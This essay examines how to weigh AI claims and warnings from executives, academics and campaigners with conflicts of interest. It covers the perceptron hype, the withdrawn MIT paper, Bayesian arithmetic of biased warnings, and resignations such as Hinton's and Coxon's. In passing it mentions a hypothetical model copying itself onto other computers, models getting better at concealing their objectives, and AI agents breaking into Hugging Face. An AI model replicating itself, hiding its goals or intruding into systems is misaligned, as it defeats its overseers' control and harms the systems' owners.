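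Counting keywords is a crude way to measure which dangers people are studying. Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety, so a paper on predicting share prices with a language model could count as research on a high-risk area. The count also leaves out companies' unpublished research. Companies have records of how millions of people use their products, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason not to publish what those records contain.

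Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with existential risk for drawing researchers away from present harms, but counting papers can't show why anyone chose a topic. They want companies to disclose more data, and they have an interest in that remedy because they work for the AI Disclosures Project. The remedy is still reasonable, because someone could find no exaggeration in any of a frontier lab's papers and still have a distorted picture of its products because of the papers it never published.

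### The perceptron

A university laboratory and the US Navy publicized one of the first learning machines. In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, demonstrated his perceptron in Washington. After about 50 attempts, an IBM computer running his program learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also reported that a first version able to read and write would take about a year and cost $100,000.

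Rosenblatt gained fame and support for his research, and the Navy, which funded it, gained a reputation for supporting forward-looking work. He later complained that reporters had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but the newspaper attributed the grand predictions to the Navy and to Rosenblatt himself. Sumner and colleagues found a similar pattern in health news half a century later.

It was obvious within a year or two that the machine did not read and write as promised, but it took longer to show what a simple perceptron could never do. The machine multiplied each input by a number called a weight, added up the results and output yes if the total exceeded a threshold. It learned by adjusting the weights after mistakes. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ*, and should output yes only when exactly one input is 1. It must output no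 when both inputs are 0, so *θ* cannot be negative. It must output yes when either input alone is 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *θ*. But then their sum is also greater than *θ*, so the machine wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1, however long it is trained.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved more general limits of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), eleven years after the demonstration. They had a reason to look for weaknesses, because they preferred a rival approach to AI that competed for the same government money. But their proofs were correct, and anyone who knew the mathematics could confirm them.

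In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert guessed that adding more layers to the perceptron would not help much, which they presented as a judgment rather than a theorem. Many readers took the book as a verdict on the whole approach, and most funding for neural networks disappeared. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams persuaded much of the field that networks with several layers could learn useful things. The academic exaggeration of 1958 therefore took about eleven years to correct, and the academic pessimism that followed took about seventeen. Machines descended from the perceptron can now talk, see and write, but there is no accepted test of whether they are conscious.

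### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described more than 1,000 scientists at a large, unnamed American company that had introduced an AI tool to its research teams in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents. The best scientists benefited most, and 82% of the scientists said they enjoyed their work less.

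Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, and David Autor, another leading labor economist at MIT, praised the paper in the Wall Street Journal. Acemoglu did so even though he had predicted only modest economic gains from AI. Economists had very few experiments on AI and scientific discovery, and this one seemed to answer several of their questions.

In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew about materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who then alerted MIT. That May, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the public archive to remove the paper and a leading economics journal to withdraw it from consideration, and said that the student was no longer at the university. MIT did not explain what it had found, citing privacy law.

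The student had the most to gain, since few economists get that kind of attention in graduate school. AI companies also received a strong endorsement, though there is no sign that any of them paid for it. The correction took about six months, which is quick for academia but slow compared with the hours Thomas Bloom needed to correct OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems. Almost nobody could check the data because they didn't know which company it came from, so readers relied on the reputation of the professors who praised the study. Frontier labs ask for the same kind of trust when they describe systems that nobody outside the lab has used.

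MIT's complaint was about the data, not about exaggeration of a real result, so the case is weak evidence of how often ordinary professors exaggerate. It does show that experts can miss problems in a study outside their specialty, even when they have no financial reason to believe the results.

### Why nobody has compared the two groups directly

The percentages from medicine don't transfer to AI, because press releases about language models seldom give health advice. The comparable exaggeration would be to go from a benchmark score to a claim about a whole profession, and Sumner and colleagues' 40% can't be used to estimate how often universities do that.

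AI results should be easier to check than medical ones in some ways, because another laboratory can test a public model in an afternoon, while a drug trial can take years. But medicine has rules that AI mostly lacks, such as requiring researchers to register a trial and name its main outcome before they see the results. Without such a rule, an AI researcher can run 50 benchmarks and publish only the best three. As in medicine, AI researchers probably sometimes promote their work beyond the evidence, and funding is probably associated with favorable results, but these effects could be larger or smaller in AI.

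No study has yet scored executives and academics on the same scale. Sumner and colleagues could compare every press release with a scientific paper, but there is no equivalent document for checking an interview with a chief executive. Executives also talk about future products, while professors mostly write about completed experiments. It is harder to be accurate about the future, so a simple comparison of how often each group exaggerates would partly measure that difference in difficulty.

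A fairer study would sample claims by both groups about the capabilities of released models and remove anything that identified the speakers. Raters would then compare each claim with the model's technical report and with independent tests. If 40% of executives' claims and 20% of academics' were exaggerated, about 80 claims from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the true figures were 40% and 33%, the study would need about 740 from each group. Sumner and colleagues spent three to four hours on each press release and its accompanying documents. At that pace, the larger study would take one person almost three years.

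Even that study would have to leave out claims about unreleased systems, because the raters could not see the evidence for them.

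## How to weigh a warning from someone with an interest

Most people who hear an executive describe an unreleased AI system will never see the evidence. They have to decide how much to trust the speaker, knowing that the speaker gains or loses something by being believed.

### When an interest is relevant

Answering a claim by pointing to the speaker's motives is an *ad hominem* argument, one aimed at the person. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* explains that logic textbooks typically treat such arguments as fallacies, on the grounds that a motive is irrelevant to the merits of a position.

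Readers can set aside a speaker's interest when the speaker has offered something to check. Suppose the head of an AI company says her newest model can copy itself onto other computers. If she releases the model and instructions for repeating the test, her shares in the company don't matter. If she says only that her engineers have seen it happen, her word is the only evidence, and it is sensible to ask what she gains from the claim.

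In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993), the philosophers Erik Krabbe and Douglas Walton discuss a similar case. Wilma argues that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company, which she had not mentioned. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is reasonable, but that people easily overestimate how much it proves. Wilma now has to support her claim, which she could do by citing an independent investigation.

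Bob could have objected to Wilma's position whichever side she took. If she had called acid rain a serious problem, he could have asked why she works for a coal company. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma. Dario Amodei is in much the same position, since critics can say he is selling a product if he calls AI safe and advertising its power if he calls it dangerous. A critic who would have objected to either statement has told us very little about the one Amodei made.

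The philosopher John Woods similarly concludes in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that it is not a mistake to doubt a speaker on personal grounds, as long as the doubt is provisional.

### Judging the danger itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, want people to stop discussing executives' motives and instead examine the arguments about how smart machines would behave. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page that accompanies the book, they write that whether a danger is real doesn't depend on whether talking about it is profitable.

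Yudkowsky and Soares are correct about the logic. They also say that they and others gave these warnings years before the labs existed, with "zero corporate incentives". That is true, though they had other incentives. Yudkowsky's research institute depended on donations from people who shared his fears, and he and Soares now have a book to sell.

The advice is hard to follow for anyone who cannot assess the arguments. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He gives the example of a man in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to someone describe the passing traffic. The man has some reason to believe the descriptions at first. If he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he should trust them much less, even though he has learned nothing new about the traffic.

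Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert's competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A listener who considers only that an executive owns shares ignores the four kinds of evidence other than interests and biases.

Someone with no interest may also lack the expertise to judge the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Lina Khan, who as head of the FTC in 2023 put the chance that AI will kill everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent". Khan had no AI company to promote, but she is a lawyer and could not have learned from her job whether the right figure was 15% or 1%.

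In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* raises doubts that novices can reliably pick the better expert. A listener may therefore do everything Goldman suggests and still be unsure, which is sometimes the right result.

### The arithmetic of a biased warning

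A listener can calculate how much a warning should change their estimate of a danger. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. An executive who profits from attention would have a 90% chance of warning about it if it were real and a 60% chance if it weren't. Out of 100 such dangers, 20 are real and the executive warns about 18 of them, but also warns about 48 of the 80 that aren't. Of the 66 warnings, 18 are correct, so a listener who hears one should raise their estimate from 20% to about 27%.

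Silence from an executive who is quick to warn is more informative. The executive says nothing about 2 of the real dangers and 32 of the other cases, so without a warning, the chance of a real danger falls to 2 in 34, or about 6%.

Suppose 20 of 100 possible dangers are real, and a speaker who loses by speaking up warns about each real danger with probability 0.5 and each unreal one with probability 0.1. On average, the speaker warns about 10 real dangers and 8 unreal ones, so a warning raises the chance that a danger is real from 20% to about 56%. Silence is weaker evidence, because the speaker keeps quiet about half of the real dangers. It lowers the chance only to about 12%.

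The strength of a warning as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. The ratio is 1.5 for the executive (0.9/0.6) and 5 for the second speaker (0.5/0.1). The listener multiplies the original odds by this ratio to get the new odds. The original odds were 1 to 4, so the executive's warning makes them 1.5 to 4.

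All these inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | New estimate, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 21% | 56% | 83% |

Two people can discount an executive's warning by the same amount for self-interest and still reach very different conclusions, because one thought the danger 5% likely before hearing the warning and the other thought it 50% likely. Arguing about the executive's motives won't resolve a disagreement that comes from those starting estimates.

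In the first row, the executive warns whether or not the danger is real, so the listener should ignore the warning and leave their estimate of the danger unchanged. A self-interested warning is evidence against a danger only if the speaker is *more* likely to warn when the danger is imaginary, which would be strange. Reasoning that "the chief executive says it's dangerous, so it must be safe" goes too far.

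Which row applies depends on whether warnings help or hurt the speaker, and for AI companies this is unclear. The evidence that warnings of danger help sales is weak, and warnings can bring lawsuits and frighten customers. An executive who is hurt by giving a warning belongs closer to the last row than the second.

The weight of a warning also depends on how well the speaker can judge the danger. Suppose a researcher has no stake in the matter and always says what she thinks, but can tell real dangers from imaginary ones only 70% of the time. She warns about 14 of the 20 real dangers and 24 of the 80 imaginary ones, so her warning raises the chance that a danger is real from 20% to 37%. That is a smaller increase than the reluctant speaker's warning produced, because a ratio of 5 requires good judgment as well as candor. Her accuracy may be lower than 70% for forecasts about machines that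 nobody has built.

### Several speakers with the same interest

The same warning from five executives should count five times only if each executive decides separately whether to give it, and people with the same interest don't. Counting it five times would mean multiplying the odds by 1.5 five times, which would raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 65%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that warnings are good for business in general. If they are, every executive warns, whether or not the danger is real. If they aren't, each executive makes a separate judgment and warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. A single executive then warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, as before.

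The chance that all five warn is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.66 if the danger is real, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.50 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.33, which brings the listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is real to 25%. Five warnings are slightly weaker evidence than one because, when everyone warns, it looks more likely that they benefit from doing so.

If four executives warn and the fifth doesn't, the listener's estimate jumps to 94%, because warnings can't be good for business in general, so the four must have been using their judgment. Real incentives are never this all-or-nothing, so the 94% isn't realistic, but disagreement among people with similar interests does make their opinions more informative. In 2023 the heads of the frontier labs warned of extinction, while Satya Nadella and Jensen Huang dismissed the idea. That split is informative unless only labs gain by warning.

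The same problem affects academics who trained under the same adviser, apply to the same funders and read the same papers. Goldman argued that a second expert adds no evidence if they would have agreed with the first whether or not the first was right. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects that this principle does not always hold. It could fail, for example, because followers choose whom to follow. A professor who repeats Geoffrey Hinton's warning without testing any model has still chosen to trust Hinton over Yann LeCun, and if she is a good judge of her colleagues, her choice is some evidence for the warning.

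### Statements against interest

American courts sometimes admit a statement as evidence because it went against the speaker's interests. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if that person is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

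In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police found cocaine in a man's car, and he confessed but said the drugs belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest covers only the parts that hurt the speaker, not the parts that shift the blame, even when both are in the same confession.

A useful way to weigh a company's warning is to ask whether it hurts the company. When Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, the disclosure hurts the company, though it also protects it from lawsuits. The founders' remark that they are building something immensely powerful does not hurt the company at all. When Amodei says the AI industry lied about the risks, the accusation mostly hurts his rivals.

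The legal rule is about belief, and so is the economists' idea of a costly signal. Neither can show that the speaker is right.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google in May 2023, after about ten years there, and told the New York Times that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had acted responsibly.

Hinton gave up a salary when he resigned, but this was not a great sacrifice for someone close to retirement. He was 75, had already sold his start-up to Google for $44 million, and told another interviewer that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. His larger loss was probably one of pride, because he was saying that neural networks, which he had spent half a century developing, might turn out to be a disaster. He told the Times that part of him now regretted his life's work.

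Before 2023, Geoffrey Hinton was famous among computer scientists. Afterward he had a huge audience among the general public. His 2024 Nobel Prize was for his early research, but it made people listen more to his warnings. Someone who enjoys attention could have found this worth what he gave up.

Hinton's departure is still good evidence that he means what he says, since he could have retired comfortably without criticizing anything, but it is weaker evidence that he is right. He knows as much as anybody about how neural networks learn. But his forecast about radiologists went wrong because he misjudged hospitals, and a forecast of human extinction also depends on what governments and companies will do.

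### Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

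Coxon gave up shares by resigning from Anthropic when he did. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their stock. (Fortune's headline says he spent three years at the lab, but that was his combined time at OpenAI and Anthropic.) If he had waited two more months, he would have owned his first shares shortly before Anthropic's record public offering. Other researchers have resigned over safety, but Mills notes that they had usually worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their stock by then.

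Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still owns shares in OpenAI. His posts could have raised the value of those shares if warnings of catastrophe make investors think AI is powerful, or lowered it if such warnings lead to strict laws. So his stake may or may not have been a motive for the warning. Serazio counts the warning as part of the industry's sales pitch, even if unintended, but Coxon quit just before a payout, which is unusual for someone trying to sell.

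Coxon also gained a public role. Two months later he spoke to about 200 people at Stanford, according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026). He said he felt he was still "shouting into the wind", and that people "need to start publicly freaking out more". That last remark is some reason for caution, because someone who wants the public to be more frightened has an incentive to exaggerate, even if he earns nothing by it.

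Coxon worked with people at both labs and could hear for himself whether they were afraid, so his account of what they believe deserves a good deal of weight. But his claim that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" is a forecast, and his four months at Anthropic and his lost shares don't make it much more reliable than the same forecast from a well-informed outsider.

He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. The first statement weakened his own case, and a campaigner who only wanted to damage the company would have left it out. Its inclusion makes the rest of his account easier to believe.

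Grayson reports that Coxon said at Stanford that Huang and David Sacks, who have both advised President Trump on AI, "only say things that benefit their stock price". Taken literally, that would mean nobody should listen to anything Huang says. Krabbe and Walton call this move poisoning the well, and Coxon's critics could use it against him because he has OpenAI shares.

### Employees who stay, and employees who are fired

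Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares. His admission is hard to read as advertising. But the head of a safety team may get more money and staff if people think safety is an unsolved problem, and Anthropic probably tolerates such candor better than most companies would.

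Dismissals are harder to interpret. In October 2026, three people whom OpenAI had fired said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). These workers didn't choose to lose their jobs, so the loss is weak evidence of what they believe. Both sides also have an interest in their own account. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see what the workers had said before OpenAI fired them.

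A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity if the speaker expected to make it, even if it never happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though he thought refusing would cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take shares from former employees who refused. Kokotajlo's decision is just as informative as if he had lost the shares, because he expected to lose them when he refused.

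### Professors and professional critics

Few academics stand to lose anything as clear as a block of shares. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and LeCun, began warning about catastrophic AI in 2023, after decades of helping to build it. Like Hinton, he had to admit that his own work might be harmful. In 2025 he started a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop safer AI, and warnings now help him raise money for it. His first warnings are therefore somewhat better evidence of what he thinks than his latest ones, though he has presumably learned more since.

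Independent safety researchers have a more unusual conflict of interest. The nonprofit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and the next wave of such money depends on the AI companies' share listings. These researchers need the public to worry about AI, but they also need the companies they investigate to be worth a lot of money. It is unclear how this affects their work. They might go easy on a lab whose share price will pay next year's salaries, or they might exaggerate the danger because their grants are for addressing it.

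Academics who dismiss the danger have interests too, whether a company like LeCun's or a reputation built on doubt. Well-known critics are also predictable, so another dismissal from them should barely change a listener's estimate. Suppose a critic would dismiss a danger with probability 0.95 if it were imaginary and 0.9 if it were real. A listener who starts with a 20% estimate that the danger is real should lower it to 19% after a dismissal, but raise it to 33% if the critic concedes that the danger is real. The same applies in reverse to Yudkowsky, who has been warning about superhuman AI since the early 2000s. Another warning from him adds almost no evidence by itself, although his arguments may be worth reading.

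Concessions are therefore worth looking for. When Bryan Caplan admitted that he would probably lose his bet about AI and his exams, he gave better evidence of progress than an enthusiast's praise would have. An AI enthusiast's admission that a favorite model had failed would be equally informative.

### What happens when speakers disclose a conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let the audience make allowances. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from a distance. Each volunteer got a suggestion from an adviser who could study the jar up close.

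Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and on average they suggested about $16. Others earned more if the guess was high. Disclosure made their advice more biased: they suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know how the advisers were paid, and about $24 when the volunteers did.

The volunteers discounted the advice more after disclosure, guessing about $6 below the advisers' suggestions instead of about $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the volunteers' guesses were still about $1 higher than they would have been without disclosure.

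The researchers suggest two reasons. The advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected, as the company in the cheap-talk model does. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate because the listener had fair warning. Both reasons could apply to a chief executive, since everybody knows that chief executives own shares.

The results of later experiments are more mixed. The same team found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure made people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people heard about the conflict from a third party or could decide in private. But in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found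 no significant effect in either direction.

Disclosure seems to work better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. This is encouraging for universities, where a professor can decline a consulting fee, but less so for AI companies, whose founders can't easily avoid owning them.

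Experts may also fail to use information about conflicts of interest. In a randomized trial published in the medical journal BMJ in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues gave some peer reviewers, but not others, the authors' conflict of interest statements. The two groups scored the papers about the same. Perhaps the reviewers judged the papers purely on their merits, as Yudkowsky and Soares would like, or perhaps they didn't know how much to lower a score for a conflict.

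These experiments mostly involved small sums and strangers who would never meet again, so we can't use them to estimate how much Altman or a Stanford professor exaggerates. But they do suggest that people who know a speaker has a conflict of interest still don't discount the speaker's claims enough.

### Company ties that policy papers left out

Disclosure has its limits, but readers can't discount for a tie they don't know about. In the article on evidence-based AI policy that Casper and colleagues criticized, five of the seventeen authors didn't disclose company roles. Besides the firms already mentioned, the companies included Together.ai, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which new AI laws might affect.

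The publishers' later note about unlisted affiliations is a poor substitute for a list, because readers learn that they should be suspicious but not of whom. Anyone willing to search for seventeen names could have found most of the ties, but a busy legislator would not have tried.

The authors wanted governments to have strong evidence before adopting far-reaching rules, as a company facing such rules would. If a co-founder of an AI company had instead called for strict rules immediately, leaving out the affiliation would have been just as improper, but it would have hidden a reason to take the author more seriously.

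Excluding the five authors would still leave twelve, so the missing ties hardly destroy the article's authority. But the twelve don't provide independent support, because all seventeen had to agree on one text.

A government that listened only to researchers without company ties would also lose many of the people who know how the systems work. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. It would be better to hear from company-linked researchers, with their ties disclosed at the start, and from someone who has none.

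### Questions to put to any speaker

A listener can use any of this without estimating probabilities. The following questions apply whether the warning comes from an executive, a professor or a campaigner. The first can make the others unnecessary, so it is best asked first.

- Can somebody check the claim without trusting the speaker? If so, wait for the check, or look for one that already exists.
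- What would this person have said if the claim were false? If the answer is "the same thing", the statement is worth very little, however sincere it sounds.
- Which part of the statement hurts the speaker? Give that part more weight than the rest.
- What did the speaker expect to lose by saying it, and what have they gained since? Look for fame and invitations as well as money.
- How could the speaker know? An engineer can report what a model did last week and what colleagues are afraid of. Nobody can report what will happen in 2035.
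- What does the speaker tell other audiences? When Altman appeared before Congress in May 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and economic effects among his concerns but left out the threat to human existence, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction.
- Do the people who agree have separate reasons for agreeing, or the same employer, funder or teacher?
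- Who pays the speaker now, who used to, and who might next year? A professor hoping for a job at a lab won't have to list it anywhere.
- What would make the speaker admit to being wrong, and by when?
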